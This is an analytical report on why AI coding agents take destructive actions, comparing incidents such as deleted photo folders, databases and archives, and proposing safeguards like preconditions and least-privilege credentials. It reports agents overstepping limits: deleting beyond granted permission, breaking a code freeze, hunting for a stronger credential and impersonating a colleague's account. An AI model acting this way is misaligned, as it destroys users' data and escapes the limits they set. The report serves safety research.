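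A later case raises the same question, with even less evidence to answer it. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes in its series *Coding Agent Horror Stories* how the investor Nick Davidov let Anthropic's Claude Cowork tidy his wife's desktop in early 2026. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. The agent may have forgotten the limit, misidentified the folder or disregarded his instruction, any of which would have had the same visible result.

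### When the command did something else

In July 2026 an agent had a harmless plan but wrote a command that did not carry it out. The Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, keeps a digital archive of ancient inscriptions and coins. Udaya Kumar P L, who directs the project, asked Claude Code, running the model Fable 5, to clear an application's cache. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* prints the command.

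The command was meant to find each cache folder, pass its name to a second command through a placeholder, and delete the folder's contents. An outer shell processes such a command before an inner shell does, and only the inner shell receives the folder's name. The agent put the inner instruction in double quotation marks, so the outer shell replaced the placeholder with nothing before the name was available. This changed "delete everything under [this folder]" to "delete everything under /", the top of the file system.

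The agent was working in a Linux system that ran inside Windows and had access to the computer's Windows drives, so the deletion spread to those drives. The deletion ran for about four minutes. The agent noticed and tried to stop it, but a safety filter blocked it twice, and Udaya had to shut the system down by hand. The society lost about 15 per cent of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites. Recovery software found the names of the deleted files but not their contents, because the drive had already erased them.

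Single quotation marks would have prevented all of this. The error was a slip if the agent knew the rule but wrote the wrong character, and a mistake if it thought double quotation marks would work and wrote the command it intended. The CyberSec Guru attributes the error to a misunderstanding of how the two shells interact, but gives no evidence of what the model knew. The command also looked harmless as written, because it named only cache folders.

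Other cases look more like slips at first. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's reading of a log from a user's Mac, on which Claude Code had run the command "rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/". The first three names look like project folders, but "~/" refers to the user's entire home directory, and the command deleted most of what was on the computer. Claude concluded that the agent had included "~/" by accident.

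That may be right, but Docker describes a case from November 2025 with a different cause. Claude Code had created a folder named "~". When it later tried to remove that folder, the shell interpreted the symbol as the home directory. The agent had typed the command it intended but was mistaken about how the shell would interpret it. The same thing could have happened on the Mac, but the command alone does not show whether it did.

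An agent's own label for its error is no more reliable than its longer apologies. One agent explained a loss with "Sorry, typo", which would make it a slip. But Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* attributes the loss to the agent misidentifying the home directory as a temporary backup, which is not a typing error. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from the same outlet, attributes another loss to a collision between variables. If one name in a script stood for two different things, that could be a slip or a mistake, depending on whether the agent had noticed that the name was already in use.

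### How the cases compare

The confidence ratings below apply to the error category. It is often easier to be sure that an agent carried out its plan than to say which kind of error the plan contained.

| Incident | False belief or lost instruction | Category | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | The new folder existed | Mode error | Moderate |
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Perhaps that the database was empty or a development copy; the agent also broke the freeze | Mistake or mode error for the deletion; lapse or violation for the freeze | Low |
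| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The instruction to wait for approval | Lapse | Moderate |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The deletion would affect staging only, and the agent was entitled to make it | Knowledge-based mistake | Fairly high |
| Mythic Society, July 2026 | Perhaps that double quotation marks would preserve the placeholder | Slip or mistake | Low |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | The mirror contained only ordinary folders | Rule-based mistake | Moderate |

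In three of the six cases, the available evidence suggests that the agent executed its call correctly but acted on a false belief. Gemini CLI was wrong about the state of its environment, Claude Code about its target, and the agent at PocketOS about both its environment and its own authority. This finding is more certain than the category assigned to each case, because it holds whether the Gemini case is a mode error or a mistake.

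OpenClaw is a fourth case if Yue is right about the cause. Compaction would have removed her instruction, and the agent would have acted correctly on the false belief that it was free to delete. The error would have begun as a lapse, but by the time the agent sent its commands, nothing in its context would have contradicted the plan. Replit is probably a fifth, but if the agent knew it had no permission, its action was a violation and does not belong in this group. None of the six cases is clearly a slip.

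These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents make each kind of error, because all six cases caused a loss, or at least a scare, large enough for somebody to write about, and most came with a quotable apology. The numbers also depend on which cases are included. Adding the deleted home directories would add several more possible slips.

Slips may also be missing because users and agents can repair them quickly. The clearest slip among these accounts is in a comment in the Frontpage discussion. An agent wrote that it would remove one unused function from a file, then deleted the whole file. It noticed in the next step and restored the file from version control, so nobody lost anything and the press didn't cover it. Another participant reported that Claude had deleted a whole file when asked to remove a single test. But the press can miss mistakes too, and the Railway customer who lost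 a disk of backups received no replies on the forum.

Some reports blame the agent for damage done by another program. A user who had accused Claude Code of repeatedly destroying uncommitted work later found that a tool the user had written was resetting the directory at regular intervals, according to a correction quoted on Hacker News.

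## Do larger collections of agent failures show the same pattern?

The six incidents above are too few to show how often agents faithfully carry out a plan based on a false belief. Four research teams have labelled much larger samples of failed runs. In three of the samples, bad plans and false beliefs clearly outnumber errors that are certainly failures of execution. The fourth, taken from software bug reports, shows the opposite. None of the teams set out to study destructive actions.

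### How the teams labelled failures

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (*AgentRx*, 2026) collected 170 failed runs from 11 task settings, including customer service in a simulated shop (with GPT-4o), fault-finding in cloud services and open-ended web research. In each run they looked for the first failure the agent did not recover from and gave it one of nine labels. Three people labelled 30 of the runs independently. Their average agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

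Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, looking in each for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Claude did the labelling, and the team has no figure for agreement between human coders. In 59 per cent of the runs where a comparison was possible, Claude placed the fault within one step of the point that human annotators had called decisive. The team found that the type of fault was the hardest thing to label. Most of the runs come from the public Who&When collection, which also supplied about a third of Barke's sample, so the two studies are not independent.

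In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. The agents handled airline bookings, retail orders, files, customer records and medical records. The team divided each task into sub-tasks and labelled the first one that failed, but reported no figure for agreement between coders. The paper's full breakdown by category covers only the 53 failures of GPT-4.1, and some percentages in the text do not match that breakdown.

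The bug reports come from *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026), which covers 1,196 failures found in discussions and code changes in 229 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share software. The search ended in August 2025. The failures involve many models. A software engineer labelled them with help from a language model. When a second person independently labelled 150 of them, agreement (kappa) was between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on the type of label.

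### The counts re-sorted

The table sorts each team's categories by Reason's three stages. False beliefs, including mode errors, are in the planning column because an agent that has misread a result can still do exactly what it intends. The figures for Barke's study are calculated from rounded percentages, so one run is unaccounted for.

| Study | Planning, including false beliefs | Execution | Storage | Does not sort | Cause outside the agent |
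|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues, 170 runs | 65: misread tool output 52, plan that does not fit the user's goal 13 | 1: invalid call | 0 | 58: departure from instructions or plan 41, invented information 17 | 45: incomplete request 21, blocked by safety or access rules 10, system failure 8, no suitable tool 6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 95 runs | 40: wrong decision despite adequate information | 0 | 0 | 43: fabrication 25, observation misread or dropped 10, faulty handoff between agents 8 | 12: tool interface 7, defective task description 4, environment 1 |
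| Song and colleagues, 53 runs | 30: tool output processed wrongly 14, information not found 13, wrong belief about current location 3 | 0 | 0 | 23: ran out of turns or tokens 12, user's instruction not followed 7, rule broken 4 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, 1,196 bug-report failures | 129: reasoning | About 300: actions the agent got wrong | At most 49: knowledge and memory | 247: self-monitoring 139, other 108 | About 470: actions that failed for external reasons |

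Planning errors outnumber errors of execution and storage most clearly in Barke's sample. Even if every failure in the "does not sort" column were an error of execution or storage, there would be 59 of those errors and 65 planning errors. Under the same assumption, Wang's sample would have 43 errors of execution or storage and 40 planning errors.

But Barke's result depends on counting misread tool output as a planning error, because it accounts for 52 of the 65 planning errors. Reason classed a train driver's misreading of a red signal as green with slips and lapses, which are execution errors. If misread tool output belongs there too, planning errors fall to 13 and execution errors rise to 53.

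An experiment by Song and colleagues somewhat supports that alternative. Their agents often got simple operations wrong, such as comparing prices or averaging a list of times. When the researchers gave the model only the information needed for the operation, it consistently got the answer right. The model could do the operations, but the rest of the context seems to have interfered, which in a person would look like inattention rather than ignorance.

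These errors are still better placed in the planning column when the aim is to choose a safeguard. An agent that miscalculates an average then acts on the wrong figure as it intends, so a check that compares the call with the plan would not catch the error. The same is true of an agent that retrieves part of a patient's history and takes it for the whole. In Song's medical tasks, the tool returned only some of the records by default, and failures to find information accounted for 10 of GPT-4.1's 11 failures.

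### Categories that hide slips and lapses

Three of the four teams had no separate category for slips and lapses, so the zeros in the table do not mean that these errors never happened.

Barke and colleagues come closest to separating slips from mistakes, because they distinguish between an agent that departs from a correct plan and one that forms a wrong plan. However, their category for departures also includes taking steps that nobody asked for and breaking a company policy, which could be a lapse, a mistake or a violation.

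Invented information is an equally mixed category. In Wang's sample, some agents reported the result of a lookup they had never performed, which looks like a false belief. Others gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, which would be a lapse if they had meant to fill it in later. Barke's version of the category also includes leaving out relevant information, which could be a failure of storage.

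Tool selection raises the same difficulty. In an example from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an agent wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen. The annotators labelled this a tool selection error. Under the definition used here, it is a slip. An agent that chose an unsuitable tool and called it as planned would have made a mistake, but it would get the same label.

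Deshpande's team had four people with software experience mark every error in 148 runs by o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reviewers later changed the markings on about 5 per cent of the steps they checked. The team reports a combined figure for badly formatted output and failures to follow instructions, which made up 353 of the 841 errors. Bad formatting is usually an error of execution, but a failure to follow instructions could be of any kind. Execution probably looks more important here than in Barke's sample because the count includes errors that did not decide the outcome. About 44 per cent of the errors in the combined group had little impact. The researchers also provoked some errors by adding rules, such as a limit on the length of printed output.

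Wang's data contain another hint of hidden slips. Claude labelled the symptoms of each failure as well as the original fault, and it found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 43 of the 95 runs. If those labels are right, slips or something like them are very common. But the count may be too high, since most of the mismatches that a program detected in the poker study were the program's own errors. Claude also traced 33 of the 43 runs back to a wrong decision or a fabrication, so even if a slip occurred in those runs, it may not have caused the failure.

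*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has the best figures on lapses, with a separate category for limits of memory. Among 1,145 failed runs by the small model GPT-4o-mini, 64.9 per cent were planning errors and 18.3 per cent were memory failures. For Claude, planning errors made up 46.5 per cent of failures, while memory failures, forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 6.6 per cent. A language model assigned the labels, and the human annotators who checked a subset agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.61). The "planning error" label is also broad, covering 94.9 per cent of failures in tasks that involve acting in a physical or simulated space.

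Most of these agents are one or more generations behind those of late 2026. Written reasoning has since narrowed the gap between what models judge to be right and what they do, which would make slips rarer still. But newer agents also work for much longer, so their contexts are compacted more times and they have more chances to lose an instruction.

### Why bug reports point the other way

Li and colleagues place 77.3 per cent of their GitHub failures at the execution stage and classify only 0.7 per cent as planning failures and 1.0 per cent as mismatches between plan and execution. At first, this seems to contradict the other studies.

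Definitions explain part of the difference. Li's team defines the execution stage as the period that begins when the agent starts to act. It includes an outage at an outside service, an agent that keeps retrying a failed call, and a bad decision made halfway through the work. The PocketOS deletion might well have counted as an execution-stage failure, because the agent decided on it after running into a problem. In 47.5 per cent of the GitHub failures, the main cause lay outside the agent.

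The contradiction remains after excluding failures with external causes. About 300 of the failures that occurred while an agent was acting on its surroundings were the agent's own fault, typically wrong tool arguments or malformed commands. By comparison, there were at most 129 failures of reasoning. This is evidence that execution errors are common.

The most likely explanation for the rest of the difference is that developers report the failures they can see. A malformed call produces an error message that someone can paste into a bug report, but an agent that follows a poor plan to the end leaves no obvious fault in the software. Li's team also coded 397 failures described in research papers, and planning failures made up 8.1 per cent of them, more than ten times their share on GitHub. The researchers warn that neither figure measures how often planning failures occur, and that their data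 cannot separate differences in reporting from differences in the failures themselves.

### Failing a task is different from destroying something

In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or outside system. The agents gave wrong answers or never finished. Song's agents could delete files, but only in an emulated file system. These samples are useful for showing how agents come to fail at tasks, but task failure and damage can each occur without the other.

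Wang's team describes a run from another collection in which both happened. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A score for the task would reflect the agent's failure to obtain the code but not the renamed account, which nobody restored.

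Damage in successful runs is even easier to miss. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested whether coding agents stayed within their assigned tasks. In the worst results, agents changed unrelated files in 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks and altered the working environment in 53 per cent of system tasks, for example by switching the project to another version or installing software. The agents often still appeared to complete the work, and those runs would be missing from a sample of failed tasks if tasks were scored only on the result.

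Samples of failed tasks probably also undercount slips. Song's team excluded errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome, such as a mistyped command, and Barke's team looked for the first failure from which the agent did not recover. Bi and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly repair their early errors. Tools also reject many malformed calls and return an error message, so the agent can try again. This may be why only one of Barke's 170 runs failed because of an invalid call.

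Both protections are weaker for destructive actions. The tool accepts a wrong but valid name such as "orders-prod", and the agent cannot correct the error if the data are gone. Slips could therefore account for a larger share of destructive actions than of failed tasks, though how much larger is unknown.

Some failures do not show up as failed tasks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a continuously running personal assistant. Each went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic check passed. In one, the software saved an error page instead of news, and the model, working correctly on bad input, turned the page into a report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the system, and used no independent coders. Even this list leaves out failures that nobody has noticed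 yet.

### Collections of damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which covers 207 incidents and exploits involving files, comes closest to a sample of destructive actions. Agents wrote to or overwrote files in 44 per cent of them, deleted files in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. The harm extended beyond the agent's project in 42 per cent of the reports. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40 per cent of the losses were at least partly permanent.

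These figures describe what happened to the files, not what the agent intended. The collection also includes exploits, in which an attacker may have supplied the bad intention.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is larger, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. The AI security company Enkrypt AI hosts its project page. The registry separates harm that occurred, such as the deleted database at Replit, from attacks that researchers only demonstrated, such as EchoLeak. This distinction is necessary for counting damage, but it does not separate slips from mistakes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also uses real incident reports, along with 185 research papers, to classify how coding agents cause harm.

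Because the registry links each record to its sources, other researchers could sort the cases of actual harm by what the agent had planned. They would need two coders working independently and a "cannot tell" category. That category would probably be large, because many incident reports contain only the command and the loss.

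## Do people and agents notice when their own intention is wrong?

People often notice a slip because what they did differs from what they meant to do. When they make a mistake, they do what they meant to do, so they have no such difference to notice. Someone who wrongly believes that a coffee machine needs boiled water will boil it, pour it in and feel that everything is going to plan. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the psychology of error detection and concluded that people can notice a slip from either the action or its outcome, but a mistake only from the outcome.

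Seeing the outcome may not be enough for a person to notice their mistake. Blavier and colleagues summarise work by the psychologist Sellen, who found that the person must also have expected a particular result, be able to perceive the actual one, watch closely enough to see the difference, and connect that difference with their own action. It can also be hard to say what the right plan would have been. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may disagree about them even after noticing them.

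### What people catch

In 1984 Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reports that they noticed 69 per cent of their errors. They caught 87 per cent of execution errors, which correspond to slips, but only 52 per cent of errors in the solution method, which correspond to mistakes.

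The difference came from sudden realisations, which revealed 64 per cent of the execution errors and 23 per cent of the method errors. Suspicious results revealed similar shares of both, 22 and 26 per cent. An earlier experiment, *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), found that people caught 25 of 56 errors, most often because a calculation had produced an extreme value, a warning that is missing when a wrong method produces a believable number.

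Rizzo and colleagues got a less clear result in 1987. Sixteen people thought aloud while solving problems with a database, and they caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86 per cent. In the first condition, the complexity of the task varied over four sessions. In the second, people looked for a different item each time, but always in the same record. The table gives the percentages that Alexander reports, some of which do not add up to 100.

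| | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First condition** | | | |
| Sudden realisation | 72 | 42 | 15 |
| Suspicious result | 4 | 35 | 57 |
| Routine check | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Not noticed | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| **Second condition** | | | |
| Sudden realisation | 82 | 82 | 29 |
| Suspicious result | 4 | 10 | 37 |
| Routine check | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Not noticed | 5 | 6 | 32 |

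People caught rule-based mistakes about as often as slips in both conditions. In the first, they caught nearly as many knowledge-based mistakes too. The claim that people notice slips but miss mistakes clearly fits only the knowledge-based mistakes in the second condition.

The way people noticed their errors fits the theory better. Suspicious results revealed more than half of the knowledge-based mistakes in the first condition but only 4 per cent of the slips and lapses. A strange result can also prompt a sudden realisation, so the 82 per cent of rule-based mistakes that people noticed suddenly in the second condition may not be an exception. These labels describe how people behaved, and Sellen cautioned against treating them as mental mechanisms.

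A likely reason for the high detection rates is that a database responds at once, so someone who searches the wrong way sees a wrong or empty result and can try again. Mistakes should be much harder to notice where results are slow or ambiguous.

Sellen studied errors outside the laboratory by having 75 people record every error they made during the day and how they discovered it. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, her 1994 paper, describes a diary collection of nearly 600 errors. According to Alexander, people discovered 39.5 per cent of their errors from the outcome and 11.2 per cent from the action itself, while another person pointed out 15.6 per cent. Another 26.2 per cent were lapses, which people discovered when something reminded them of what they had forgotten.

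External constraints revealed the remaining 7.6 per cent. For example, someone who tries to open a door with the wrong key discovers the error because the door stays shut. The figure depends on how many constraints people met during the day, so a low figure does not mean that constraints work badly. A diary also contains only the errors people noticed, so it cannot show how many they missed.

In a study Barker published in 1962, an observer watched nine nurses give medication and recorded 93 errors, including missed doses, wrong doses and drugs that nobody had ordered. The nurses noticed none of them. Barker estimated that about 51,000 such errors occurred in a year, during which staff filed 36 reports. When a patient got worse, staff tended to blame the illness or a reaction to the drug, so even a visible outcome did not lead them to the error. Barker sorted the errors by what happened to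 the dose, so the study doesn't show how many were slips.

Alexander's study used aviation incident reports. Most of the errors were lapses and mistakes, and in most cases air traffic control had to step in. There were few slips, probably because pilots corrected them before they caused anything worth reporting. The same may happen with AI agents.

### Crews that explain away the evidence

Researchers often cite a 1984 study by Woods for the claim that people cannot see their own misdiagnoses. He analysed how crews handled simulated emergencies at nuclear plants. As Blavier and colleagues summarise it, operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but only outsiders identified wrong diagnoses.

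A later synthesis of real and simulated emergencies supports a slightly weaker claim. Woods and colleagues report that wrong assessments were corrected "primarily" by other crew members with a fresh point of view, so some operators may have corrected themselves.

Woods and colleagues use the term "fixation" for the failure to revise an assessment. The first diagnosis is usually reasonable given what people know at the time. The situation then changes, and they miss the new evidence or explain it away. Some people repeat the same action although it achieves nothing. Some try one explanation after another but never consider the right one, and others insist that everything is fine.

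Misleading equipment can make a wrong belief even harder to abandon. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which a physician started a pump to deliver a drug that lowers blood pressure. The pump sounded an alarm because a valve in the tubing was closed. The physician opened the valve and restarted the pump, but someone had assembled it in a way that let the drug run freely. Its sensor counted drops, and a continuous stream has no drops, so the pump again indicated no flow.

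The patient's blood pressure fell, and the physician switched the pump off, but the drug kept flowing. The team searched for the cause, saw that the pump was off and ruled out the pump. They did not find the source until the bag was nearly empty. They had noticed the low pressure quickly and treated it well enough that the patient came to no harm, but they could not connect it with the pump while they believed that switching the pump off had stopped the drug.

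Trained crews often reach the right diagnosis. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied 38 cases in which crews from two nuclear plants faced faults their written procedures did not fully cover. Most crews worked out what was wrong, but in each scenario about one in ten had difficulty finding the source of the problem and responding to it.

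Some operators also caught their own errors by asking whether their procedure was bringing them closer to their goal. Crews that noticed they were in an unproductive loop could look for another procedure. People therefore have some chance of noticing a bad plan without outside help when they have an explicit goal and can see whether they are making progress towards it.

A wrong diagnosis can do more damage than a slip because it guides many actions. Woods, Roth and Pople point out in *Cognitive Environment Simulation* that operators who misread the state of a plant may deliberately switch off several safety systems because they are sure none of them is needed. This happened at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The systems are meant to back each other up if one fails, but this doesn't help when operators switch several of them off.

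### What an agent can notice

An agent can also discover an error from the action or from the outcome. Its context contains both its stated plan and the tool call it has just written, so it can detect a conflict between "orders-staging" and "orders-prod". But the agent may not use this evidence. In Wang's poker study, about a third of the wrong decisions contradicted a rule that the model had just written. The study counted only decisions that stayed wrong, so it does not show how many conflicts the model caught in time.

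Tools can reveal errors by blocking them, as a lock does when someone tries the wrong key. For example, a tool may reject a miscopied identifier. Agents meet this kind of constraint at almost every step, so it probably reveals a larger share of their errors than the 7.6 per cent in Sellen's diaries. But it does not reveal a wrong intention when the call is valid.

An agent can also notice an error when the result visibly differs from what it set out to do. The agent that deleted a whole file instead of one function noticed in the next step and restored the file. At the Mythic Society, the agent noticed that its cache-clearing command was deleting far too much and tried to stop it.

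Destructive mistakes are harder to notice because the immediate result often looks like success. The agent at PocketOS planned to delete a volume, and the volume disappeared as expected. The sign of trouble was that rental firms could not find their customers' bookings, which the agent was not monitoring. Likewise, the agent that emptied a live project through Windows links was using a script meant to empty a folder, so it had little reason to be suspicious when files disappeared.

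Automatic checks do not help if they look for the wrong thing, as in the personal assistant whose hidden failures Wu studied.

The term "blind goal-directedness" dates from 2025 and describes agents that persist with a goal even when it is infeasible or harmful. Two runs described earlier fit this definition. In one, an agent waited 81 turns for a reply from the wrong colleague, and in the other, Gemini CLI tried to move files into a missing folder.

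These runs resemble fixation in people, but they could have different causes. "Blind" describes both agents' behaviour, but only the waiting agent clearly had evidence that its approach was failing, because it saw turn after turn without an answer. Gemini CLI may have received no error message to ignore. Two runs are also too few to show how common such persistence is in current models.

### Asking an agent whether it is sure

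A developer can have an agent confirm each destructive action before carrying it out. This gives the agent a chance to find a conflict between its plan and its tool call, such as a command that targets production when the plan was for staging. Confirmation may also remind the agent of an instruction that is still in its context but now has little effect on its behavior. It can't do this if context compaction has removed the instruction.

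Asking an agent whether an action is safe usually won't expose a false belief behind the action. An agent that believes a volume serves only staging will use the same belief to judge whether deleting it is safe. If it answers "yes", that shows only that the action fits the plan, which is also true of a mistake, where the plan itself is wrong.

The replay calculation from earlier shows how much a second decision could help. Suppose an agent, starting from the same context, decides to delete the database in a share p of runs. If the software has the agent decide twice, independently, and allows the deletion only if the agent chooses it both times, the share of runs that end in deletion falls from p to p².

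If p is 0.03, the share falls to 0.0009, so the second decision prevents 97 per cent of the deletions. If p is 0.96, the share falls to about 0.92, so the second decision prevents 4 per cent. In the formula that Hägele and colleagues used, the share that remains, p², is the bias, and the share removed, p − p² = p(1 − p), is the variance. Asking twice therefore prevents most of the errors that the agent makes occasionally, but leaves most of those it makes consistently. Some consistent errors are slips, such as a strong habit of writing the wrong name, and a second decision would miss these too unless the agent compared the call with the plan.

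An ordinary confirmation question is likely to do worse than this, because the second decision is not independent of the first, which is still in the context along with the reasons for it. The experiments by Okcu and colleagues with borrowed reasoning suggest that those reasons will make the agent more likely to give the same answer.

A question that hints at an error could also make an agent abandon a sound action. In the same experiments, merely asserting that another choice was correct usually overturned the model's decision. So a change of mind and a repeated "yes" are both weak evidence about whether the action was right.

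Checking can still help if it involves doing some of the work again. Allwood and Montgomery instructed people to check each step of a statistical problem in various ways after completing it, and this eliminated nine errors. Similarly, an agent can look at the system again rather than at its own reasoning. Before moving the files, Gemini CLI could have listed the folder it thought it had created. The agent at PocketOS could have looked up which environments used the volume.

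By looking before it acts, an agent can see part of the outcome while it can still change course. But it has to choose the right thing to look at. An agent that has never considered that a folder might contain links to other folders will not search for them, and asking "Have you checked everything?" does not tell it what it has missed. A developer who knows about the danger can ask about links specifically, but then the developer has supplied the missing knowledge.

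### How long there is to notice

Woods and colleagues call the time between an error and its harmful consequences the recovery interval. During it, someone can still reverse the action or prevent the harm. Detection from the outcome helps only if

time to notice + time to stop < time until the loss is permanent.

People who work with slow systems may have minutes or hours to notice a mistake. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was open for more than two hours before anyone closed it, and a correct diagnosis early in that period could have limited the damage. The PocketOS database was gone nine seconds after the agent sent its request. By the time a customer missed a booking, the data could be recovered only if someone had kept a copy.

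A longer deletion leaves more time to react but may still be too fast. The script that followed the Windows links removed the live project's 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. If it worked at a steady rate, a developer who noticed after ten seconds and stopped it immediately would already have lost around 4,700 files. An agent that runs a script and reads the result only after it finishes cannot react even that quickly.

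Noticing an error in time doesn't help if the person or agent cannot stop the action. At the Mythic Society, a safety filter blocked the agent's attempts to stop the deletion. Summer Yue messaged the agent that was deleting her emails, but her messages did not stop it.

Rasmussen, whom Woods and colleagues quote, held that recovery depends on whether people can observe the effects of an error and whether they can reverse them. If the effects are reversible, people can recover even when they don't notice the error right away. For example, if a system keeps deleted data for a week, the agent's owner can restore it when a customer reports within that week that something is missing, even if nobody doubted the plan when the agent carried it out.

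## Which constraints stop a harmful action when the agent is sure it is right?

A check against slips compares the agent's action with its intention. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes one in which the software fixes the intended target before anything runs, and a verifier then refuses an action that does not match it. The paper treats this as separate from checking whether the agent chose the right action. An agent that has wrongly decided to delete the production database will name production as its target, so its command will pass the check.

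To stop a mistake, a check has to compare the action with something the agent's beliefs cannot change, such as the actual state of the system or the authority the user granted. Suppose an agent tries to delete a volume because it believes that only staging uses it. The hosting company's records can show that production uses it too. Even if the agent believes it is allowed to delete the volume, the deletion will fail if its credential lacks that permission. If neither check catches the error, a delay before the deletion becomes permanent can leave time to notice the effects.

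### Conditions the server reads for itself

A precondition is a condition that a system checks for itself before it carries out a requested action. *StateMirror* (2026), which tests coding agents' tool calls against the actual workspace, defines H(a, s) as the set of facts that an action a presupposes but that are false in the current state s. The call is faulty if this set is not empty. When Gemini CLI moved files into a missing folder, the set would have contained "the destination folder exists". A check on the disk would have found that the folder was missing, even though the agent had not.

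Before deleting a database, a server could check four things:

- **Environment label.** The server looks up whether the database belongs to production. An administrator must have set the label, because an argument in which the agent writes "environment: staging" only repeats what the agent believes.
- **Active connections.** The server looks for applications that have used the database recently. A week of history is safer than a list of current connections, which would miss a program that runs once a night.
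- **Dependent resources.** The server looks for anything that would break without the database.
- **A recent, restorable backup.** The server looks up when the last backup ran, where it is and whether a test restore succeeded. The location matters because a backup can disappear with the original. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane complained that his backups were on the same volume as the live data.

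Experiments on other preconditions show how much a check's effectiveness depends on the source of the value it checks. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had small open models propose changes to database records while another program sometimes changed the same records first. One safeguard used version numbers. If a record changes after an agent reads it at version 17, it moves to version 18, and the database rejects any write that specifies version 17.

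When the agent supplied the expected number, 4.9 per cent of decisions still led to an unsafe write, but none did when the surrounding software recorded the number as the agent read the record. The difference arose because models sometimes wrote the wrong number. If a model wrote 18 by mistake and the record had just moved to 18, the check passed. Phi-4-mini wrote a wrong number in 43.7 per cent of its proposals, and 14.7 per cent of its decisions led to unsafe writes.

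Another weakness of version checks is that they react to every change, including harmless ones. In a scripted test, the version check blocked 80 per cent of the writes that were still safe. A check on the conditions that mattered, such as whether anything still referred to a file, blocked none of those safe writes and stopped every unsafe write of the kinds it covered.

The check and the action have to happen in a single step. Zheng and colleagues also tested software that checked first and wrote afterwards. When they forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5 per cent of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When the changes were randomly timed, at most 0.2 per cent of writes were unsafe, because the gap is short. However, a single unsafe deletion can lose a database.

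Dependent resources are particularly difficult to handle because the reference is often stored elsewhere. In 100 trials, another program added a reference to a file while the agent's deletion was starting. Every time, the check for references found none and the deletion went ahead. The team fixed this by making both programs wait for the same lock, so the check could run only after the other program had finished.

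Preconditions can also help an agent complete its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) placed four checks between GPT-4o mini and the database of a simulated airline, whose tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. With the checks, the agent completed 42.0 per cent of tasks correctly, up from 29.6 per cent, because refusing a cancellation left the reservation intact and gave the agent another chance. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though the team ran that test only once.

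In one airline task, which comes close to the problem of a confident agent, a user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy does not allow. Agents without the checks handled this correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts, while agents with the checks did so in all 16. The check looked up the reservation, so it worked even though the agent believed the user.

Reddy and colleagues chose to let a call through if the check crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. Blocking the call in that case is safer if it would delete something permanently.

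### Limits on what the agent may do

Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task needs them. An agent that needs to clear staging databases could instead receive a credential that works only in staging, so that it cannot delete production databases even if it is sure it should.

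A credential can limit where an agent acts and what it does there. An agent that repairs a production database needs access to production, but it may only need to read and change records, not delete the whole database. Credentials can also expire. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's connection service for AI tools uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects they cover. This would help against an agent that searches for a stronger credential, as the one at PocketOS did, provided it can't find an older token.

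It also matters who can widen the limits. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026), the data owner sets a maximum grant, which the policy for a particular agent can narrow but not widen. A developer who configures an agent carelessly therefore cannot give it more than the owner allowed.

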